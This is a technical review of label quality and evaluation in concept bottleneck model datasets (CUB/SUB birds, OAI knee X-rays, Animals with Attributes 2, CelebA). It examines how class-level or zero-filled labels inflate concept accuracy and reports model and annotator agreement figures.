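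Changing an attribute sometimes made the species hard to recognise. Volunteers recognised 27 of the 33 species in more than half of the images they checked, but the western grebe, the Pacific loon and the green violetear were often no longer recognisable. This matters little for testing whether a model detects the new attribute, but it matters more for the claim that a model predicts the attributes listed for the species, because a model can do that only if it recognises the species.

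Bader and colleagues report that 98.9% of SUB's labels are correct for the 17 shared attributes, compared with 57.5% of CUB's, but the two figures measure different things. For SUB, volunteers said whether a named attribute was present, with "somewhat" counting as half. For CUB, the figure is the share of photographs whose original worker agreed with the attribute in the species' class-level list. Because of majority voting, this agreement can hardly be below 50%, so 57.5% is close to the minimum.

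A second check is fairer to CUB because volunteers, like CUB's workers, had to pick the attribute from all the options in its group. They chose the intended attribute in 94.0% of cases. SUB's labels are still clearly more reliable than CUB's, partly because SUB's filtering removed difficult images, while CUB kept them.

### How concept bottleneck models scored

The table shows how often each model marked the new attribute as present and how often it still marked the old one, which is no longer in the image. The last column gives the share of CUB's test labels that each model matched. The final two rows are reference points for a model that recognises the species and outputs that species' attribute list, and for one that always answers "absent".

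| Predictor | Marks the new attribute | Still marks the old attribute | Match with CUB's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, class-level labels | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| Joint CBM, class-level labels | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| CEM, class-level labels | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| Independent CBM, per-image labels | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| Joint CBM, per-image labels | 27.1% | 32.9% | 86.0% |
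| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |
| Correct species plus table | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always "absent" | 0% | 0% | about 80% |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin flip would. That baseline isn't very informative, since a model that marks everything as present would score 100%. Comparing the two columns is more useful, because a model that ignored the image would mark the old and new attributes about equally often. The two CBMs trained on class-level labels marked the old attribute, which was no longer visible, more often than the new one, by 8 and 12 points. Both models match about 97% of CUB's labels, so their accuracy on those labels did not reveal the failure.

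The two CBMs marked the old attribute in about half of the images, however, so they are not simply looking up the species' attribute list, which would mark it every time. They may have partly detected the change, or the change may have led them to mistake the bird for another species, whose list lacks the old attribute and may happen to include the new one.

Training on per-image labels reduced the share of images in which the independent CBM marked the old attribute from 48% to 26%, and the model marked the new attribute slightly more often than the old. This fits the finding of Saralajew and colleagues that models trained on per-image labels rely less on the head to predict other parts. The joint CBM still marked the old attribute more often. CBMs trained on labels weighted by the workers' certainty rarely marked either attribute, and marked the new one in only 6 to 13% of images.

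The CEM is the only model in the table that clearly favored the new attribute, by 33 points. But it matched only 81.3% of CUB's labels, about as many as always answering "absent" would, while the CEMs that Saralajew and colleagues trained on class-level labels matched about 95%. Its good result on SUB may therefore not carry over to the CEMs that researchers usually report.

### How vision-language models scored

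Bader and colleagues also tested six vision-language models, which learn to match images with text, including versions of CLIP and its successors SigLIP and EVA-CLIP. For each group of attributes, such as crown colour, the model chose from all of CUB's options and "none" the description closest to the image. Random choice would pick the new attribute 9.3% of the time and the old one equally often.

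The models chose the new attribute in 39 to 47% of images, far more often than chance, and the old one in 18 to 27%. People chose the new attribute 92.4% of the time. These models never learned from CUB's class-level labels, so majority voting can't explain why they chose the old attribute two to three times as often as chance. They probably learned from captioned pictures that blue jays have blue crowns. The tendency to infer an attribute from the species therefore doesn't come only from CUB, and CBMs that use CLIP in place of human labels may inherit it.

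The percentages for the two kinds of model aren't directly comparable, because a vision-language model must choose one option from a group, while a CBM makes a yes-or-no prediction for each concept and can mark several colours or none.

### Are generated images a fair test?

The CBMs were trained on photographs, but SUB's images come from a generator. Image networks can fail badly on changes that people hardly notice, as in the drop from 71.0% to 14.4% on speckled photographs. A CBM might therefore miss the yellow crown because the whole image differs from its training photographs, rather than because the model relies on the species.

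Some evidence counts against this objection. The species classifier recognised all 20 ordinary generated images of each of the 33 species, so these images were not foreign to at least one network trained on CUB. However, this evidence is partly circular, because Bader and colleagues chose the species whose images the classifier recognised. The classifier was also not a CBM. The filtering also made the test easier, because it kept attributes and images on which a question-answering model was confident.

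The pattern of errors is stronger evidence. Only about 20% of class-level labels are "present", so a network that can't interpret an unfamiliar image should mark most attributes as absent. The CBMs trained on certainty-weighted labels did this, so unfamiliar images could explain their scores. But the independent CBM with class-level labels marked the missing attribute as present in 48% of images. It must have relied on something else about the bird that it associated with that attribute, because the relevant part no longer showed it.

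Running the same CBMs on generated images of unaltered birds would measure how much the image generator contributes to the failures. If the CBMs marked a blue jay's real crown colour nearly every time, the failures on altered birds would come from the substitution, but if they did so only half the time, much of SUB's effect would come from the images being generated.

Tests on real photographs agree with the SUB results, although they remove evidence instead of replacing it. In the blurring test by Saralajew and colleagues, the CEM's score for a concept barely fell when they blurred the part the concept describes. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell only 0.003 more than when they blurred an unrelated part. They cite two earlier studies with similar results. Raman and colleagues found that hiding a region of a CUB photograph changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 points, whether or not the region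 was relevant to the concept. Jeon and colleagues deleted the region a concept describes and found that the concept scores of CBMs built without human labels kept 87 to 90% of their value.

Unfamiliar images can't easily explain these results, even though blurring also makes a photograph unusual. Unfamiliarity should change the scores, but they hardly moved when blurring removed the evidence for them. SUB's main finding, that many CBMs trained on CUB predict attributes from the rest of the bird, therefore doesn't depend on generated images. Its exact percentages might, so 40.8% isn't a reliable estimate of how often a CBM would detect an unusual crown on a real bird.

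## The Osteoarthritis Initiative knee X-rays: missing readings filled with zeros

Koh and colleagues tested CBMs on CUB and the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a long-running American study of knee arthritis. CUB's concept labels came from crowdworkers, and majority voting made them identical for every bird of a species. OAI avoids both problems because radiologists read its X-rays and every knee has its own labels. However, the radiologists read most of the features only in participants who had arthritis at some point in the study, and Koh and colleagues filled in zeros for everyone else.

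### Who read the X-rays

OAI enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a raised risk of it, and X-rayed both knees at repeated visits. Koh and colleagues used X-rays from the first visit and from visits 12, 24, 36 and 48 months later. They kept the 4,172 participants with basic demographic and clinical records, which gave 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. Participants contributed almost nine observations on average, out of a possible ten. Koh and colleagues split the data by participant because two X-rays of the same knee a year apart look much alike. They used 2,456 people for training, 421 for validation and 1,295 for testing.

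The final label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade (KLG), which is 0 (normal), 1 (doubtful), 2 (minimal), 3 (moderate) or 4 (severe). A knee reaches grade 2 when it has a definite bone spur and grade 3 when the gap between the bones has also clearly narrowed. A grade 4 knee also has large spurs, severe hardening of the bone and deformity.

Radiologists also scored up to 18 features of each knee. Most features have separate scores for the thighbone and the shinbone on both the inner ("medial") and outer ("lateral") sides.

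| Feature | Scores per knee | Readers | Participants | Kept as concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint space narrowing | 2 | two | everyone | 2 |
| Bone spurs (osteophytes) | 4 | one | grade 2 or more at some visit | 4 |
| Hardened bone (sclerosis) | 4 | one | grade 2 or more at some visit | 4 |
| Cysts in the bone | 4 | one | grade 2 or more at some visit | 0 |
| Calcium deposits in cartilage | 2 | one | grade 2 or more at some visit | 0 |
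| Worn-away bone (attrition) | 2 | one | grade 2 or more at some visit | 0 |

Two expert readers assigned the KLG of each X-ray. A third reader joined if one chose 0 or 1 and the other chose 2 or more, or if they disagreed about the direction in which the grade had changed between visits. If the third reader's grade matched one of the first two, it became the final grade. If it matched neither, all three met and agreed on a grade. When the first two readers disagreed in any other way, such as choosing 3 and 4 at a single visit, the more senior reader's grade was used. Two readers also graded joint space narrowing by a similar procedure, but a third joined only when they disagreed about the direction of change.

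The boundary between grades 1 and 2 was therefore checked most thoroughly. The other eight concepts in the final dataset rely on one person's reading, as CUB's original answers did, though here that person was trained to read X-rays.

### How closely readers agree

Skirzyński and colleagues marked OAI's label noise as impossible to check and did not mark the dataset's concepts as subjective. However, *ClinNet* (2026), which describes a knee-grading system, calls the KLG inherently subjective and cites earlier findings that readers disagree with each other and with their own previous readings, especially in early disease. The feature scores follow an atlas of example images, but they also depend on the reader.

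The accuracy of networks trained on the readings is an indirect measure of how consistent the readings are. In *Automatic Grading of Individual Knee Osteoarthritis Features in Plain Radiographs*, Tiulpin and Saarakkala (2020) trained a network on OAI and tested it on MOST, a similar study whose original group had 3,026 people. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.90 and 0.94 for narrowing on the two sides of the knee, 0.79 to 0.84 for bone spurs and 0.82 for the KLG. They report that this is better than the agreement previously measured between human readers. But the network gave the exact KLG only about 67% of the time, averaged over the five grades.

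Agreement was much lower for milder knees, with kappa between 0.26 and 0.49 depending on the feature, compared with 0.66 to 0.96 for knees of grade 3 or 4. (The published figures for grades 0–1 and for grade 2 are identical, so one set is probably a copying error.) Kappa tends to be low when a feature is rare, which explains part of the drop. Still, OAI's missing readings all belong to people with healthy or doubtful knees, where features are hardest to judge.

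### From 18 readings to 10 concepts

Koh and colleagues took most of their processing from an earlier analysis of the same X-rays. The main assumption in that analysis was that participants who never reached grade 2 in either knee had none of the unscored features, so it set their missing scores to zero.

After the zero-filling, almost all knees of grade 0 and grade 1 had the same concept labels apart from joint space narrowing, so a label predictor could not separate the two grades. Koh and colleagues therefore merged them into a single grade 0 and moved the other grades down by one, which left a scale from 0 to 3. Of the 8,892 OAI knees graded at the first visit in *Automatic Detection of Knee Joints and Quantification of Knee Osteoarthritis Severity* (2017), 39% are grade 0 and 18% are grade 1. The merge also removed the distinction that readers find hardest. This made the task easier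 for both the ordinary network and the CBMs, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them, but errors on the merged scale are not comparable with errors on the usual one.

Koh and colleagues then dropped every feature that was absent in at least 95% of the training data, because the network had too few examples to learn from and including these features made its grades worse. This removed eight features, which recorded cysts, calcium deposits and worn-away bone. (The main text of their paper still lists calcification among the concepts.) The filled-in zeros counted as absences. If about 54% of the observations had real readings, a share estimated below, a feature that radiologists found in 9% of the knees they examined would appear in less than 5% of the dataset and be dropped. Worn-away bone is the closest of the 18 features to the deformity that marks the highest grade, so the remaining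 concepts describe that grade incompletely.

Some scores, such as those for narrowing, have fractional parts that record change in one person over time, so 1.2 in one patient isn't worse than 1.0 in another. Koh and colleagues dropped the fractional parts, so that 1.6 became 1, because nobody can deduce them from a single X-ray. They then rescaled every concept to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data.

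### Two identical knees with different labels

Two invented participants, A and B, illustrate the effect of the zeros. Each has a grade 1 right knee at the first visit, and the X-rays of those knees look the same, with a small spur on the inner side of the shinbone. A stays at grade 1 or below in both knees at every visit. B's left knee reaches grade 2 at the 36-month visit, so radiologists score all 18 features of both knees.

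| Right knee, first visit | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing (2 concepts) | 0, read | 0, read |
| Spur, inner shinbone | 0, assumed | 1, read |
| Other spurs (3 concepts) | 0, assumed | 0, read |
| Hardened bone (4 concepts) | 0, assumed | 0, read |
| Grade after merging | 0 | 0 |

Patient A has ten concept labels for each knee at each visit, and eight of them are assumptions. Over two knees and five visits, that makes 100 labels, of which radiologists produced only 20.

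The two labels for the spur differ because of something that happened to B's other knee three years later. A concept predictor that receives only the first X-ray has no information about this, so training penalises it for A if it detects the spur in both knees and for B if it misses both. Koh and colleagues removed the fractional scores because they depend on other visits, but the rule for filling in zeros makes the labels depend on other visits too.

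The filled-in labels also depend on the final grade, because zeros are assumed only for knees in the merged grade 0. A label above zero for any spur or hardened bone therefore means that the participant reached grade 2 in some knee at some visit. If everyone had real readings, some knees in the lowest grade would be labeled with small spurs, and the concepts would match the grade less closely.

Counts from MOST confirm that some knees of grade 0 or 1 have spurs. In the Tiulpin and Saarakkala test set, 5,302 knees have a spur on the inner shinbone, but only 4,922 knees are grade 2 or higher. Even if all of those had such a spur, at least 380 of the 6,821 knees of grade 0 or 1 (5.6%) must have one too. This figure covers only one of the four places where OAI's readers scored spurs. Some of the people with grade 0 or 1 knees may have had arthritis in the other knee, so spurs could be rarer among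 the OAI participants who never reached grade 2.

### How much of the dataset is assumed

Tiulpin and Saarakkala dropped every knee with a missing score and were left with 19,704 from all of OAI's visits. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations, so roughly 46% of theirs may have had zeros in place of readings, though the two sets don't cover exactly the same visits. *Application Of Vision-Language Models For Assessing Osteoarthritis Disease Severity* (2024), which turned the feature scores into captions such as "mild osteophytes", used 2,604 participants who had both kinds of score. That is 54% of OAI's 4,796 participants, which suggests a similar share of missing readings.

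The assumed labels are concentrated in the merged lowest grade, which combines grades 0 and 1. At the first visit, 56% of knees had these grades. If that share held across all visits, about 20,500 of the 36,369 observations would be in the merged grade. Only 5,066 of the fully read knees are, so radiologists probably never scored the spurs and hardened bone in about three quarters of it.

Dropping these knees, as Tiulpin and Saarakkala did, skews the sample toward arthritis by cutting the share of grades 0 and 1 from 56% to 26%. The healthy knees that remain all belong to people who have arthritis elsewhere or develop it later. A CBM could instead be trained on the unread knees too, with their eight missing concepts left out of the concept loss. The network would then learn spurs only from real readings and still learn the grade from all the knees. Scoring a random sample of the unread participants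 would show how often the zeros are wrong.

### How accurate the models were

Koh and colleagues measured accuracy by the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true values. The grade ranges from 0 to 3. For the rescaled concepts, always predicting the average gives an RMSE of about 1.

| Model | Grade error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
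| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Network trained on grade and concepts side by side | 0.425 | – |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (linear probe) |

At the first visit, OAI's knee grades have a standard deviation of about 0.84 on the merged scale, so always guessing the average grade would give an error of about 0.84. The best CBMs halve that error and beat the ordinary network by 0.023, a small margin but larger than the variation between training runs. On CUB the CBMs were less accurate than the ordinary network, so OAI is better evidence that a bottleneck need not reduce accuracy.

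A concept error of 0.53 leaves about 28% of the variance in the concept labels unexplained. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85 between predicted and labelled values, close to the 0.84 that Koh and colleagues report when they compare the CBMs with probes. (Elsewhere in the paper they give 0.87 or more.)

Part of this accuracy could come from the zeros, since a model that recognises a healthy pair of knees gets all eight assumed labels right. Tiulpin and Saarakkala's published score counts allow an estimate of this effect for the four spur concepts. Suppose 46% of observations have assumed zeros and the rest have scores like those in the fully read set. A predictor that knew only whether a participant's scores were real or assumed, and guessed that group's average, would have an error of 0.82 to 0.91. This is better than 1 but much worse than 0.53, so the CBMs must also have learned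 to recognise different degrees of disease.

The CBMs also learned more than the grade. Knees of the same grade can have disease on either side of the joint, and about one in five recorded narrowings in the fully read set is on the outer side, so the grade alone doesn't determine which side is affected. Linear probes on a network trained only on the grade recover the concepts with an error of 0.68 and explain about 54% of the variance, compared with 72% for the CBMs. A grade lookup can't account for this advantage on OAI, though a species lookup could account for the CBMs' advantage over the probes on CUB.

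### Why a quarter of the data was enough

A sequential CBM matched the ordinary network with a quarter of the training data, about 5,300 observations, each with ten concept labels as well as the grade.

Koh and colleagues offer a simplified analysis of when concepts save data. They assume that the concepts are noisy linear functions of the input and that the final label is a noisy linear function of the concepts, and compare an independent CBM with a model that predicts the label directly from the input. With k concepts, an input of d numbers, label noise σ_Y² and concept noise σ_C², the ratio of the CBM's excess error to the direct model's is at most

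((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

when the training set is very large. Excess error is the error above the best that such a model could achieve. An X-ray has far more than ten pixels, so k/d is almost zero, and the ratio depends on the noise. If the concepts are a quarter as noisy as the label, the CBM has at most 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the direct model's excess error. If the concepts are four times as noisy, the limit rises to 80%.

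OAI's reading process points towards the less favourable case, because two people read the grade and one person read most of the concepts. But the assumed zeros contain no reading noise, because the same rule produced them all. Zero-filling may therefore explain some of the saving in data. Repeating the experiment on the fully read knees would test this, though that set has fewer healthy knees. The saving may also arise because the ten concepts describe where the disease is and the grade does not.

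### Correcting two concepts

For the intervention experiment, Koh and colleagues corrected each concept alone on the validation set, ranked the concepts by how much this improved the grade prediction, and used that order for every test knee. After two corrections, the grade error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3, which cut the squared error by nearly half.

The independent CBM had the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected, because its label predictor had learned from the same kind of labels that the oracle supplies. A joint CBM that gave the concept loss little weight got slightly worse when corrected. Replacing the three-layer label predictor with a single linear layer also made corrections less effective, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. One possible reason is that the grade depends on the worst part of the joint, so severe narrowing on one side is enough for a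 high grade, and a weighted sum can't express that rule well.

The large gain from two concepts comes partly from how radiologists define the KLG. A definite spur separates grade 1 from grade 2, and definite narrowing separates grade 2 from grade 3, so someone who supplies the spur and narrowing scores has supplied much of what defines the grade. Koh and colleagues chose the task because doctors already use these concepts to assign the grade, and a dataset whose labels were unrelated to its concepts would be a poor test of a CBM. But the experiment measures how well the model reconstructs a scoring rule from the scores that go into it. A prediction target that radiologists don't derive from those scores, such as a patient's later need for surgery, would show whether corrected concepts also help predict outcomes they don't define.

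The source of the corrections adds to this dependence, because radiologists produced both the grade and the concept labels from the same X-rays. If the same radiologist did both, one who mistook a shadow for a spur might record the spur and also choose grade 2. The oracle would then supply the mistaken spur as a correction, moving the model's grade towards the mistaken label. Koh and colleagues do not report whether the same radiologists did both.

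For participants with assumed labels, most of the corrections did not come from a radiologist. If the model correctly detects participant A's spur, the oracle changes the score from 1 to 0. The predicted grade then moves towards 0, which is A's grade after merging, and this counts as an improvement. A radiologist would have left the score at 1. For most unread knees, a radiologist would probably have recorded zeros too, so the problem affects only knees with small or doubtful features.

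Koh and colleagues see a hint in the results that a radiologist working with a CBM could do better than either alone. They reason that the corrections come mostly from one reader, while the grade comes from a more careful process, and that similar networks already agree with the consensus grade about as well as individual radiologists do. They add that proving it would take careful studies with people. In such a study, radiologists who took no part in OAI's readings would correct the concepts on knees that others have graded. The study would also have to compare them with radiologists who simply assign the grade, since an expert who can score ten features of a knee can usually grade it without a model. Correcting concepts might help a less specialised doctor more, one who can see that the joint space has narrowed but isn't sure how the findings combine into a grade.

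## Animals with Attributes: one attribute table for each species

Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), the most used concept dataset after CUB, has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, mostly species but also a few breeds such as the dalmatian. All its concept labels come from one table with a row for each kind of animal and a column for each of 85 attributes. The table is about 25 years older than the photographs, and nobody checked the photographs against it. Every concept label is therefore an assumption about its photograph, whereas Koh and colleagues assumed only some of the labels in the knee data.

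### From ratings to yes-or-no labels

Osherson and colleagues collected most of the ratings in the table for a 1991 psychology paper, *Default Probability*. Kemp and colleagues extended them for a 2006 paper on software that discovers categories. ISTA (2017), the Austrian research institute that hosts AwA2, credits both groups. The raters judged how strongly they associated each attribute with each animal, such as "stripes" with "tiger". Rohrbach, Stark and colleagues report in *What Helps Where* that the associations come from the judgments of ten people.

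Lampert and colleagues averaged the responses and labeled an attribute "present" for an animal if its average was above the mean of the whole table, and "absent" if it was below. Suppose the mean is 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and "smelly" averages 19 for one animal and 21 for another. The two animals get opposite labels, but if one of the ten raters had scored the first animal 20 points higher, both would have been labeled "present".

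Graded ratings keep this distinction. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) used them in its comparison of methods for recognising unseen animals because earlier work had found that yes-or-no attributes performed worse. CBMs usually learn from the yes-or-no version. For instance, PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.awa2* loads that version and copies each species' row to every photograph of that species.

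Xian and colleagues also created AwA2 to replace the 30,475 photographs in the first Animals with Attributes, which other researchers could not download because the licences did not allow it. They collected new photographs from Flickr, Wikipedia and other public sources, and none of these photographs appear in the old dataset. They kept the 50 animals and left the attribute table unchanged.

The number of photographs per species ranges from 100 for the mole to 1,645 for the horse. A white horse, a brown horse and a close-up of a horse's head all have the same 85 labels. AwA2 has about 3.2 million image–concept pairs, but their labels come from only 4,250 table entries.

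CUB's class-level labels at least summarise answers about individual photographs. *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (2022) used four attribute datasets and computed the class table for three of them, including CUB, by averaging the labels of each class's images. The fourth, AwA2, has no per-image answers, so nobody can use it to repeat the comparison that found 82% agreement on CUB or to test corrections with per-image labels.

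*VL-Taboo* (2022), a study of vision-language models, filters the attributes in each animal's row to fit individual AwA2 photographs. It keeps only those that the model under test scores as similar enough to the image, about 20 per class on average. This removes some attributes that the photograph doesn't show, but the labels then depend on the model being tested.

### Recognising animals without training photographs

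To test zero-shot learning, the recognition of classes without training images, Lampert and colleagues trained on 40 animals and tested on 10 others. For those 10, the system had only their rows in the attribute table.

Their main method, Direct Attribute Prediction, first trains a separate classifier for each attribute. The classifier for "spots" treats every photograph of an animal with "spots" in its row as a positive example and all other photographs as negative ones. For a new photograph x, the method scores each unseen animal c by multiplying over the M attributes:

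score(c) = ∏ₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ)

Here aₘᶜ is the value of attribute m in the animal's row, p(aₘᶜ | x) is the classifier's probability for that value, and p(aₘᶜ) is the share of training animals with that value. Suppose the classifier gives "spots" a probability of 0.9 and 20% of the training animals have spots. An animal with spots gets a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and one without spots gets 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The method multiplies all 85 factors for each animal and chooses the animal with the highest product.

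A second method, Indirect Attribute Prediction, identifies which training animals the photograph resembles, then calculates attribute probabilities from those animals' rows in the attribute table. It explicitly uses the kind of species lookup that could explain high concept accuracy on CUB. On AwA2, Xian and colleagues measured 46.1% accuracy for the direct method and 35.9% for the indirect one. Random guessing among the ten animals would give 10%.

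These figures come from a revised set of test animals, because six of the original ten, including the leopard and the giant panda, are among the 1,000 ImageNet categories that Xian and colleagues' image network was trained to recognise. On the original ten, the direct method scored 58.7%. Some of the difference could be because the new animals are harder, but Xian and colleagues also found that every method did better on the overlapping animals than on the others.

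An ordinary CBM cannot classify species it wasn't trained on, because its label predictor must learn weights for each species from examples. Researchers could still leave ten species out of the concept training and compare the model's predicted concepts for them with their rows in the attribute table. This would show whether the model only recalls rows it has learned.

### Attributes that a photograph cannot show

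Skirzyński and colleagues describe AwA2's concepts as physical attributes and give "stripes" as an example. The list in PyTorch Concepts shows that fewer than half of the 85 attributes describe the animal's body:

| What the attribute describes | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 36 | stripes, hooves, tusks, long neck, big |
| Movement, surroundings or company | 23 | swims, ocean, cave, group, domestic |
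| Habits, abilities, character or native region | 26 | smelly, fast, nocturnal, insects, timid |

No photograph can establish the 26 attributes in the last row. They include smell, speed, strength, agility and intelligence, as well as whether the animal is fierce, timid, active, inactive or nocturnal, and whether it hibernates. Five name foods and six name ways of feeding, such as "scavenger" and "stalker". A photograph can show a cow eating grass, but not that the species lives on plants. Two more record whether the animal comes from the New World or the Old World.

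The other two groups of attributes are also hard to see in many pictures. Four of the body attributes concern teeth, which are hidden when the mouth is closed, and "big" is hard to judge without something for scale. A photograph of a polar bear in a zoo doesn't show its Arctic habitat.

A model can predict an attribute that the image doesn't show by recognising the animal and recalling its row in the table, or by inferring the attribute from visible features, such as a meat diet from sharp teeth. Such inference is reasonable and could work for species that were not in the training data. But concept accuracy on "hibernates" measures only agreement with the raters' opinion of the species, because the prediction can't be checked against the image.

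Concept accuracy can also be high for an invisible attribute because the attribute is rare. For example, blue whales and humpback whales eat plankton, but few of the other 48 animals do. If the table marks only these two as plankton eaters, a predictor that always answers "absent" is right for 48 of the 50 animals.

Correcting such an attribute is also of little use. Unlike a bird's wing colour, an attribute in AwA2 is often harder to identify than the species. Most people who know that an animal hibernates know it because they have recognised the animal. If a simulated expert marks "plankton" as present, the choice narrows to about two whales, although the photograph doesn't show what the animal eats.

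### How concept models and CLIP match the table

Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three models on AwA2. The first was an ordinary network. The second used CLIP to score how well each photograph matched the names of the 85 attributes, then predicted the animal from those scores with a linear classifier. The third added a trainable layer that adjusted CLIP's scores using a few concept-labelled photographs from each class.

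| Model | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.0% | – |
| CLIP's concept scores | 90.1% | 49.0% |
| CLIP with the trained layer | 93.2% | 81.1% |

Looking up attributes by predicted species gives a baseline for concept accuracy. If the ordinary network output the table row for each species it predicted, it would match about 97% of the attribute labels, well above the trained CLIP model's 81.1%. This would hold even if its wrong predictions were random, because two species' rows differ on at most about half of the attributes on average.

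Selvaraj and colleagues' "concept accuracy" is probably not the share of yes-or-no labels that match, though. They report 24.4% for CLIP on CUB's 312 attributes, where always answering "absent" would match about 90% of the labels. Counting only the concepts a model ranks highest would explain such a low score. If so, 49% and 81% can be compared with each other but not with the 95 to 97% that CBMs reach on CUB.

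Selvaraj and colleagues conclude that CLIP's concept scores do not faithfully represent the image. On CUB, they found that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to other parts of its body, which is a visual mistake. The conclusion is weaker for AwA2, because 26 of its attributes can't be seen. Selvaraj and colleagues write that concepts defined by experts ensure visual grounding, but the AwA2 concepts come from a psychology study of what people associate with animals. If CLIP gives a photograph of a skunk a low score for "smelly", the score doesn't match the table, but it isn't a visual mistake.

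The attribute names may also lower CLIP's agreement with the table. Some, such as "skimmer", "pads" and "bulbous", are hard to interpret without an explanation. When Rohrbach and colleagues tried to replace the human ratings with associations from WordNet, Wikipedia and web searches, they had to shorten the full descriptions written for the raters. They warn that shortening them loses information and can add noise.

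The trained layer's 32-point gain is not clear evidence of better vision. Its training rewards similar concept scores for photographs of the same species and different scores for photographs of different species. AwA2's labels fit that goal exactly, because all photographs of a species have identical labels. Needing few concept labels is also less impressive than it seems, since one labelled photograph of each species provides the whole attribute table.

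The linear classifier reached 90.1% task accuracy using CLIP's scores, even though those scores matched the table poorly. It learned which patterns of scores go with each animal, so it could use the score for "smelly" even if that score reflected black-and-white fur.

### Why wrong concepts often do little harm

Distinguishing 50 animals takes log₂(50) ≈ 5.6 bits, so six yes-or-no attributes would be enough if they split the animals evenly. AwA2 has 85, and the extra attributes work like an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver recover a message despite a few wrong symbols. If the label predictor scores each animal by how many predicted attributes match its row, the correct animal outscores another that differs from it on d attributes as long as at most (d − 1)/2 of those d predictions, rounded down, are wrong. Errors on the other attributes affect both animals' scores equally.

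Tigers and blue whales differ on at least 23 of the 85 attributes, judging by ordinary zoology. (The raters' table may differ on a few entries.) These are:

- **Appearance:** black, orange, blue, stripes, furry and hairless.
- **Body parts:** flippers, pads, paws, claws, teeth for eating meat and a filter for straining food.
- **Behaviour:** walking, going on four legs, eating meat, eating plankton, hunting, stalking and fierceness.
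- **Habitat:** jungle, forest, ocean and ground.

Tigers and leopards clearly differ on only four attributes: "stripes", "spots", "orange" and "tree" (leopards spend much more time in trees). A few others, such as "yellow" and "swims", are debatable.

Suppose a model gets each concept wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, so that 17 of the 85 are wrong in an average photograph. To confuse a tiger with a blue whale, it must get wrong at least 12 of the 23 attributes that distinguish them, which happens about once in 1,700 photographs. Only four attributes distinguish a tiger from a leopard. If a coin toss settles ties, the model confuses those two about 10% of the time, either by getting at least three of the four wrong or by getting two wrong and losing the toss.

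AwA2's task accuracy can therefore stay high while many concept predictions are wrong. In experiments that add random errors to its labels, an average over all 50 animals also hides most of the damage to the concepts. Similar pairs, such as the leopard and the tiger or the ox and the cow, are a better test.

The calculation assumes independent errors, which class-level labels make unlikely. A model that mistakes a tiger for a leopard and outputs the leopard's row gets all four distinguishing attributes wrong at once, so the redundancy gives no protection. Its concept accuracy on that photograph is still 81/85, or about 95%, and much of that score comes from invisible attributes, most of which tigers and leopards share.

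## CelebA: face attributes turned into a classification task

Unlike AwA2 and the processed version of CUB, CelebA (CelebFaces Attributes) has separate concept labels for every image. It contains 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities, and each image is labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling", "eyeglasses" and "attractive". It has no natural final label like a species or an arthritis grade, so researchers who train CBMs on it make one from the attributes, and how they do this largely determines which models succeed.

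### Who labelled the faces

Liu, Luo and colleagues built CelebA for *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) to train networks that find a face in a photograph and predict its attributes. According to the paper, "a professional labeling company" supplied the attributes and the positions of five facial landmarks. The paper doesn't report the company's instructions, how many people judged each picture, or whether anyone checked the answers, so readers can't tell where the company drew the line for "big nose" or "pale skin".

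Their own network matched 87% of the labels on average but only 66% for "oval face". About 28% of CelebA's faces have that label, according to Dataset Ninja, a website that publishes statistics on image datasets. Always answering "absent" would therefore match about 72% of the labels if the test set has a similar share of oval faces.

### Checks of the labels

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people independently labeled the same 1,000 random faces. They agreed on at least 95% of the faces for only 12 of the 40 attributes. For "eyeglasses" they disagreed on three faces, all with the glasses pushed up on the head. They disagreed on 512 faces for "high cheekbones", 490 for "pointy nose" and 466 for "oval face", about as often as if both had labeled at random.

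Wu and colleagues then looked for contradictory labels within CelebA. They found 5,068 pairs of images that show the same photograph of a face, with differences such as brightness. Every attribute was labeled differently within some pairs, from 10 pairs for "eyeglasses" to 860 for "pointy nose".

Finally, they estimated error rates for the 12 attributes on which people agree. For each attribute, two people relabelled at least 500 images that CelebA marks "present" and at least 500 that it marks "absent", and settled their disagreements by discussion. The table shows eight of the results.

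| Attribute | Wrong when CelebA marks it present | Wrong when CelebA marks it absent |
|---|---|---|
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Necktie | 30.0% | 1.0% |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% |

The paper's abstract swaps the two figures for "mouth slightly open". Some of these errors may come from the check itself. The annotators saw only cropped faces, so a correct label for a necklace outside the crop could count as a mistake. Short stubble also makes "goatee" and "no beard" ambiguous.

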